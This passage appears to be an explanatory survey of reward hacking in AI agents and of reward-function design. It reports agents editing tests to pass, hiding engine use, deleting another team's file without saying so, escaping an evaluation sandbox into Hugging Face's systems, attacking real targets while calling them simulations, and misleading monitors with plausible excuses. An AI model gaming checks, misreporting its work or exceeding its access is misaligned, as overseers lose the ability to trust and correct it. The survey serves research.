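The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting algorithm problems. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible when they conflict, so some of the cheating under this prompt could be a reasonable choice between incompatible orders. A second prompt dropped the request to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the worst prompt to 1% under this one, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where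 a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end the task by flagging it for human attention worked better there. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option made honest failure, as in trajectory D of the parser task, a recognised way to finish.

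A second model that reads the transcripts can catch some of the remaining cheating. In this study, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In some of the transcripts they missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated settings but let the outdated one take precedence to pass the faulty test. It cited backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

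ImpossibleBench measures what already trained models do when honest success is impossible. It doesn't give a rate for ordinary work, and it can't show which part of training produced the behaviour, because the researchers did no training. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offers some evidence on both points.

### Unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer known as a flag. OpenAI's grader checked the flag but not how the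 agent had obtained it.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of these tasks, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. The 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board, which they had improvised although they were supposed to work alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages among roughly 1,200 agents. When only a correct answer scores, an agent that stops honestly gets the same zero as one that fails after trying everything. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

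An evaluation doesn't change the model it measures, so the persistence must have come from somewhere else. The investigators examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly probed beyond the bounds of their tasks, for example by searching for hidden files or evaluation code and by testing the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this probing, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the later behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Under a method such as GRPO, rewarding the result would also reinforce the probing that came before it.

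The agents' beliefs about the grader also affected their behavior. Some of them read in the public description of ExploitGym that a solution counts only if the agent exploited the intended weakness. Most agents already had the correct flag by then, but believed it wasn't enough. In many cases they continued the intrusion for days to meet this condition, which OpenAI's version of the grader never checked. Their belief in a stricter criterion prolonged the misconduct because they saw no honest way to meet it. Adding a criterion to a reward can therefore make misconduct worse if the task remains impossible and stopping earns no reward.

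Besides the scoring, OpenAI blames unauthorised communication between agents and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards of a released product. In a later test, the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some agents that found the message board recognised what was happening and refused to take part. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that judge how an agent worked and reward it for stopping safely.

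### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became less trustworthy in general and misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call such a broad change after narrow training emergent misalignment. The team first taught models about certain hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The tasks came from the production environments Anthropic uses to train its own models.

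Outsiders had no access to Anthropic's models or training environments, so they couldn't check whether the result was general. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, repeated the experiment with four open models and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Two models were from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, with sizes from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The reward weighted passing the tests at 4 and formatting the reasoning correctly at 1. Three tricks could pass the tests without a solution: making every comparison come out true, ending the program before the tests ran, and changing the reported result to a pass. The programming problems were hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, solved only about 5% of them.

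In one version the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most of the training settings the researchers tried. In another version the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then looked for misconduct elsewhere, using general questions from an earlier study, questions about the model's goals and values, and scenarios in which it could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The table shows the share of misaligned responses for the document-trained models that learned to hack.

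| Model and run | General questions | Questions on goals and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The high figures come mostly from one scenario. For comparison, the researchers trained more models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The increase was less clear for the smaller one because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. The documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models more misaligned, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt,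 three models became more misaligned overall and the largest became less so.

Golechha and colleagues conclude that hacking appeared more consistently than broader misalignment. They suggest that a model could memorise just three tricks and exploit them without learning anything general. Smaller open models may also associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one doing it. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, and the production environments differ in too many ways to single out one cause.

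Two runs differed only in the strength of the KL penalty on drift. Both models hacked at similar rates, but the one with the stronger penalty more often described an honest attempt in its reasoning and then cheated. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed this. The researchers treat the finding as tentative because they haven't repeated it with enough runs, but it suggests that penalising drift can make hacking harder to detect without reducing it.

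*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. A model could raise its reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, by copying text to score better on an automatic metric, by altering an exposed score, or by overstating its confidence in its answer. Models often found these strategies without being told to look for them. In some cases, exploitation grew while ordinary task performance held steady or improved, so a developer who monitored only that performance would have missed the problem.

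The paper says the exploits transferred to other settings in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to others trained on its outputs, and in several cases they persisted more in the model that had learned them through reinforcement learning. This fits the AISI replication better than the idea that any cheating corrupts a model's whole character. Faisal mentions a later Anthropic study, from August 2026, which again found that cheating in training led to more serious misconduct. The effect is real in some models and training set-ups, but nobody can yet predict from a flawed reward how far it will spread.

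### Behaviour that follows the grader

Cheating can spread when a model learns the general aim of doing whatever its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar problems, call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model partway through training. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

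Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well. To find out what drives a model, researchers changed its beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

They made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. The other authority could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The measure is

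$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f\big(G_f, D_{\neg f}\big) - \text{rate}_f\big(G_{\neg f}, D_f\big)$$

Here $f$ is the feature (list comprehensions), $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. The subscripts on $G$ and $D$ show what each prefers, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code shows the feature rather than its opposite. If the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions uses them 80% of the time, and the other copy uses them 20%, the gap is 60 points. If a model tends to use comprehensions whatever either authority prefers, both copies might use them 90% of the time, for a gap of zero. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

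Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might otherwise copy the grader's preference for innocent reasons, such as inferring that users like comprehensions too.

The researchers applied the measure at several stages of an o3 reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

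The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about the grader made little difference to its behaviour at the early stage but a large difference at the late stage.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. In one, the grader gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the hacking only weakly. The researchers also trained three models to please a particular authority, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right authority each time. The rising trend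 comes from a single run of an older model, and the stages they examined do not include the version OpenAI released.

Even a perfect grader might not eliminate reward-seeking. Suppose two agents both repair the date parser and report truthfully, one because the user needs a working program and the other because it believes the grader checks. Their trajectories are identical, so any grader gives them the same reward and training favours neither. Their behaviour differs only when the grader is absent or the agent believes it is. Punishing misconduct may not help either, since the agent may learn only that this grader penalises it. A better grader still removes the reward for work that merely looks correct, but it can't establish why the agent did the work properly.

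In the AISI replication, telling a hacking model that it was under evaluation reduced its misaligned behaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. The experiment covered only two models, and Golechha and colleagues are not confident in the effect.

### Incidents without a clear cause in training

The simplest explanation for this misconduct is that training rewards success, agents find that misconduct succeeds, and they do it more. Anthropic looked for this pattern after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found only part of it. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which the model had to find a flag. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

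The investigation identified two problems. The model was reckless, tending to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and it interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When investigators restarted it from points in the transcript and made that evidence clearer, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the task history, the copies recognised much more often that the system was real. This suggests that being deep in the task affected how the model interpreted its surroundings.

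Anthropic then searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Some reinforcement learning transcripts contained biased reasoning, but its rate did not increase over training. Anthropic concludes that its training environments don't directly reward it. Biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, and more alignment training reduced it further.

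This finding is evidence against blaming every failure of this kind on a flawed reward. It doesn't rule out rewards as a cause, since a habit can enter at an earlier stage of training and persist without growing, and the result concerns biased reasoning, not recklessness. Anthropic also says it has renewed its efforts to remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's, because the two companies tracked different behaviours in different models. OpenAI's investigators saw out-of-bounds probing increase during training. Probing can lead directly to a reward, which is less obviously true of misreading the evidence about one's surroundings.

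In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

In another incident, which involved less self-deception, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it significantly less often. A clear statement of scope might have prevented some of the harm, whatever the model had learned in training.

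### When the instruction is unclear

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a November 2026 chess experiment that tests how far unclear instructions can account for apparent cheating. The experiment repeated an earlier test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model that this was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against one of the best chess programs. A win scored 1 and anything else 0. The model could access a strong chess engine, and the prompt didn't forbid using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

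Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition that described the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines or other tools. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game. Hoang next tried 41 wordings three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten new runs each. Three of those, all very short definitions such as "Own reasoning", led to no engine use. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, with no separate definition, led to engine use in one run of ten, and defining ability as "Your own knowledge" led to it in three of ten.

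Even if Astra still used the engine in 45% of games, it would play five in a row without it about one time in twenty, but the ten-run tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole drop. Once the rule was clear, Astra also gave up a near-certain score of 1 for a near-certain 0, which an agent that cared only about its score wouldn't do. In the original runs, some of what looked like cheating was probably a permissible reading of the word "ability", especially for a model that OpenAI had trained to use tools. A grader that marked those runs as cheating would be applying a rule that wasn't in the instructions, like a hidden test that requires a particular function name.

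The ambiguity doesn't explain everything. Even an agent that believed the engine was allowed could have said that it had used one. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that a user needs to know beforehand that an instruction will work, and can't try every phrasing and keep the one that succeeds. Unclear wording also can't excuse some cases in ImpossibleBench, where prompts told agents in capital letters not to modify the tests and Claude models modified them anyway.

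The distinction affects how a developer should train the behaviour away. If the agent misread the task, the instruction needs to change, and penalising the attempt may only teach the agent to avoid engines where they would be welcome. If the agent broke a rule it understood, the reward needs a term for that rule.

### How often current agents cheat

By late 2026, cheating rates varied enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports each model's share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent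 that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
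| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page, and the rest come from Faisal's report. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results, gives the same highest and lowest figures. The four open-weight models fell between 16.6% and 44.1%.

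Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from several of its neighbours. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Some of the most capable agents rarely cheat on these tasks, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Gray Swan's results don't show which change in training was responsible for the difference, and the rates could differ in situations the 25 scenarios leave out.

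The results were worse in cybersecurity. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In September, Rogero (2026) argued in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. This can be true even if the rate of cheating is falling, because a model that rarely cheats on everyday tasks may still do something elaborate when it does, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

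Sophisticated cheating is also harder to count, because human inspectors and model judges can both miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Like ImpossibleBench, this gives a reliable count, but only of the exploits the researcher thought to plant.

A model can have a low rate on ordinary tasks even when a closely related model commits serious misconduct in other settings. GPT-6 Astra is a predecessor of the model with the lowest rate in the table. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity evaluations where it could attack targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched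 off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempted, and a user of the released product might have seen less of it.

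## Choosing what to reward and how much each factor counts

Designers often write a reward by guessing numbers, training an agent and adjusting the numbers until the agent behaves as they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then ran an experiment to test how well experts write rewards this way.

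### How experts wrote rewards for a simple task

The 30 participants all had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

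Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for all others, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent along the way, which researchers call shaping.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at avoiding hunger as the best policy for the real task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. So 53% of the experts wrote a reward that failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

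The main cause was ranking the four states by how good each one seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, an agent that maximises its total over all steps can collect about 0.3 a step by standing at the water and drinking. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it receives −1 for each step it is both hungry and thirsty. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat, even though the reward puts the states in an order that looks sensible. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over an attempt.

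Trial and error can also fit a reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. This is a loose test, since the final choice could still be better with the other two. Some of the gaps were very large. With one algorithm, a reward that a participant had rejected led to 138,092 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with 1,031 for the one they submitted.

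A larger experiment without participants compared 5,196 rewards under different settings. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). A good result in a trial run may therefore depend on the settings as much as on the reward.

These results come from one grid world and mostly from students, so the percentages are weak evidence of error rates in companies that train language-model agents. But these participants knew the exact goal and only had to choose four numbers, while designers of larger tasks also have to work out the goal.

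### Faults in published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers have made similar mistakes even when they had more than an hour to design a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them in detail. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had added up weighted terms and adjusted them by trial and error.

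At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. Such habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A reward can also omit a result that matters. If it counts progress but not the passengers' experience, it does not penalise the car for accelerating and braking violently.

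The weights had faults too. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher total.

The same method shows how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose staying parked earns 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip earns 100, and crashing halfway earns −100. If $p$ is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

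$$100\,p - 100\,(1-p) = 0$$

This gives $p = 0.5$, or one crash for every completed trip. The car covers 15 kilometres per crash at that point, so this reward favours driving for any car that crashes less often than that. To require 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash at about −5 million. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest favoured driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

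Small crash penalties have a practical purpose, because an agent that still drives badly may learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value.

They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. Legal penalties are harder to convert, because breaking a law can lead to a fine, lost time or a prison sentence.

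Putting terms in a common unit doesn't help if one of them measures the wrong thing. For example, a reward for the share of the route covered gives the same average to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and declines the rest, but most commuters would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues collected their comparisons into eight checks for finding such faults. These checks appear to be the only broad method of validating rewards that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found in the driving literature.

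### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

A person can also give an agent a goal, which lists the facts that should be true at the end and uses no numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether this is easier. Fifteen people, most without AI training, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by ticking facts from a list, and as a reward, by giving points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

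Participants got 47% of the 45 reward specifications right, but only 18% of the 45 goal specifications. A frequent mistake was to tick a fact that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts the suitcase down. Five more people watched videos that highlighted the facts that stopped being true, and got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a third version, participants gave points only for facts, not for actions, and got 67% of both the goals and the rewards right.

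The scoring slightly favoured rewards, because many different sets of points can produce the same behaviour. It also accepted rewards that also allowed behaviour not shown in the video, which made up 9% of the total. Writing a reward took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

Most of the correct specifications contained more than necessary, so leaving things out wasn't the main problem here. But participants chose from a list of six or seven facts and had already seen the behaviour they were meant to describe. Someone designing a reward for a new task has no such list and may never think of a factor that matters.

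### From objectives to measurable outcomes

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (August 2026), Shi and Knox propose a procedure to replace trial and error. It is meant to let people without expertise turn a plain-language description of a task into a finished reward. They report no trained agent, experiment or user study, so the only support for the procedure is their reasoning and their proofs about some of its steps.

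In the first step, the designer lists every objective that comes to mind and asks why each one matters. The answers may suggest deeper objectives, and the designer asks the same question about those until the remaining ones matter for their own sake. The designer then finds something measurable for each. This is how it works for planning a car journey:

| Initial objectives | Fundamental objective | Measurable outcome |
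|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Take less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Cost less | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Have fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Cause less discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

(Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.)

Asking why each requirement exists removes those that only prescribe a method. For example, a penalty for entering traffic would punish a car for taking a busy road even when it is the fastest route, while a penalty for trip duration would not. In the date-parser task, "use the function with this name" would become "the parser returns the right date", unless the name mattered for another reason.

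The measures can still be poor. A car that hits a pedestrian without braking may have a lower peak acceleration than one that brakes hard and stops in time, so the collision could score better on the measure in the table. For some problems of this kind, Shi and Knox suggest breaking an objective into more concrete parts if nothing measurable captures it, or measuring one of an outcome's causes if the outcome isn't observable during training.

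### Finding a cheap set of measures

The second step reduces the list, because measuring everything may be expensive and some measures repeat others. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome it affects, assigns each outcome a measurement cost, and marks the outcomes the reward has to account for. A selection of outcomes to measure covers a given outcome if it includes that outcome or covers all the outcomes whose arrows lead to it. An outcome with no incoming arrows is covered only if it is in the selection.

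Suppose fuel and tolls determine the cost of a trip, while duration and jerk determine passenger satisfaction. Duration, trip cost, fuel and tolls each cost 1 unit to measure, jerk costs 2, and satisfaction costs 10 because it needs a survey. The reward has to account for duration, trip cost, jerk and satisfaction. Measuring all four would cost 14 units, but the designer can drop the survey because duration and jerk determine satisfaction, which reduces the total to 4. Measuring fuel and tolls instead of trip cost would also be valid but cost 1 unit more.

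In a large graph the best selection is harder to see. Shi and Knox prove that finding it is equivalent to a well-known problem called minimum cut. The graph is like a network of pipes, with water flowing along the arrows from the earliest causes to the outcomes that matter. Each outcome has a valve, and closing the valve takes as much effort as measuring the outcome. The set of valves that stops all the water with the least effort is also the set of measures that covers everything with the least effort, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently.

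The rule lets causes stand in for their effects but never the reverse. A working parser causes the test to pass, so the test result can't stand in for the state of the parser. This would have ruled out the one-item reward that scored trajectories A, B and C equally. But the rule applies only to outcomes on the graph. Peak acceleration is an effect of a collision, yet it became the measure for collisions in the first step, before the rule was applied.

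Shi and Knox assume that the designer can determine the causal graph, perhaps with help from experts. If passengers also dislike passing close to lorries but the graph has no arrow for this, both the survey and the reward will omit it. An agent can also introduce a cause that is missing from the graph. For example, a graph of the parser task might show only the parser's effect on the test result, but in trajectory B the agent also changes the result by editing the test. A graph that describes honest attempts can be wrong for an agent under pressure to raise its score, so the designer has to include actions the agent might take, not only those it should take.

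Replacing an outcome that is hard to measure with causes that are easier to measure carries another risk. The procedure is supposed to reward results instead of habits, but the agent's habits are among the causes of a result. If a designer makes this replacement often enough, the reward can end up prescribing how to drive, as many published driving rewards do.

### Fitting weights by asking for preferences

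The third step sets the weights. Shi and Knox assume a linear reward, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. With the three measures selected above, the reward for a trip is

$$R = -(w_t \times \text{minutes} + w_c \times \text{dollars} + w_j \times \text{jerk})$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves every trip in the same order. To find the ratios, the designer asks someone to choose between two invented trips. Trip A takes 30 minutes and costs $10. Trip B takes 40 minutes and costs $6. Both are equally smooth. If the person prefers A, its reward must be higher:

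$$-30\,w_t - 10\,w_c > -40\,w_t - 6\,w_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 10\,w_t > 4\,w_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{w_t}{w_c} > 0.4$$

For this person, a minute is worth more than 40 cents. If the designer began with a range of 0 to 80 cents, this answer rules out half of it. The designer could next ask whether the person would pay an extra $6 to save ten minutes, which tests a value of 60 cents a minute. If the person says no, the value lies between 40 and 60 cents. After five questions, the range is 2.5 cents wide.

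With more measures, the possible weights form a solid with flat sides. Each answer slices off part of it, and an algorithm chooses the next question so that the cut passes through a suitably defined centre of what remains. The number of questions needed grows no faster than in proportion to

$$n \log\frac{nR_0}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of measures, $R_0$ the size of the starting range and $\epsilon$ the error the designer will accept. If the error is a hundredth of the starting range, going from three measures to ten multiplies this quantity by about four. This is one practical reason to keep the list short.

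Inventing the trips lets the designer ask the question that will narrow the range most. The answers also can never conflict, because each question cuts the remaining range in two and either answer leaves some weights possible. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, but a conflict would alert the designer to a mistake. Suppose the person values a minute at 70 cents but misreads the first question and chooses B. The range becomes 0 to 40 cents, and however carefully they answer after that, the estimate can only approach 40. A wrong answer does less harm when the two trips are almost equally good to the person, because the true value is then close to the cut.

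The procedure would also not reveal if a weighted sum were the wrong kind of reward. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another. Knox and colleagues doubt that this suits driving, where success might mean reaching the destination without a collision, and no amount of time saved would make up for a crash. Shi and Knox defend the linear form as easier to compute and interpret, and say that the measures can capture any more complicated relationship. For example, one measure could be 1 if the car arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise. But then the designer has to know about the relationship before fitting the weights. The designer could detect both a wrong answer and an unsuitable formula by asking some extra questions at the end and checking whether the fitted weights predict the answers.

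### Using several measures to prevent gaming

Shi and Knox recommend using several measures for the same objective when an agent could game a single one. The designer should choose measures so that an agent can score well on all of them only by behaving roughly as the designer wants. In the parser task, a designer could combine the original test with twenty dates the agent hasn't seen and a check that the test file is unchanged. Trajectory B fails both of the added checks, and C fails the one with unseen dates.

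This describes what a good set of measures would achieve, but gives no method for finding or recognising one. A linear reward also weakens the protection, because the agent can make up for losses on other measures by raising one far enough. A taxi agent that pesters passengers for high ratings could earn a higher total reward even if the pestering slowed its trips. Limiting how much each measure can contribute, or requiring a minimum on every one, would help.

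The second step can also undo the remedy, because it removes measures that others already cover. A measure that repeats another helps catch an agent that has gamed one of the two. In the journey example, the survey was the only measure that came directly from passengers, and the procedure dropped it to save money. A designer who wants such a check has to deliberately keep the measure in the reward or use it outside the reward to monitor the agent.

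### The case for fewer and simpler metrics

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that reinforcement learning optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, and that this leads to cheating, overconfidence and flattery. He favours simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

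Acemoglu also suspects a kind of overfitting. AI companies adjust the weights of an entire model to improve it at coding, law or mathematics, and each adjustment may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He says nobody can know this for sure because the models are so complex and opaque. The AISI replication gives the idea only limited support, since its models learned to cheat on coding tasks more consistently than they misbehaved elsewhere.

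In his reply in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) objects to the proposed confinement. He reads it as restricting the use of AI, which would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few people, and he would rather deal with the problems as they appear. The disagreement is about how freely people should be able to use AI, so a developer can accept Gans's argument and still restrict what one agent can do in a particular job.

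Acemoglu's advice to use simpler metrics conflicts with using many measures only if "simpler" means "fewer". Protection against gaming depends on how hard each measure is to fake. The table illustrates this with the parser task, giving the share of criteria that each trajectory satisfies under three rewards. The first reward uses the original five criteria. The second adds "the report describes a completed fix" and "the report sounds confident". The third keeps only "other dates parse" and "report true".

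| Trajectory | Five criteria | Seven criteria | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs the parser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: edits the test | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| C: recognises the test's input | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0 |
| D: finds no fix, says so, stops | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

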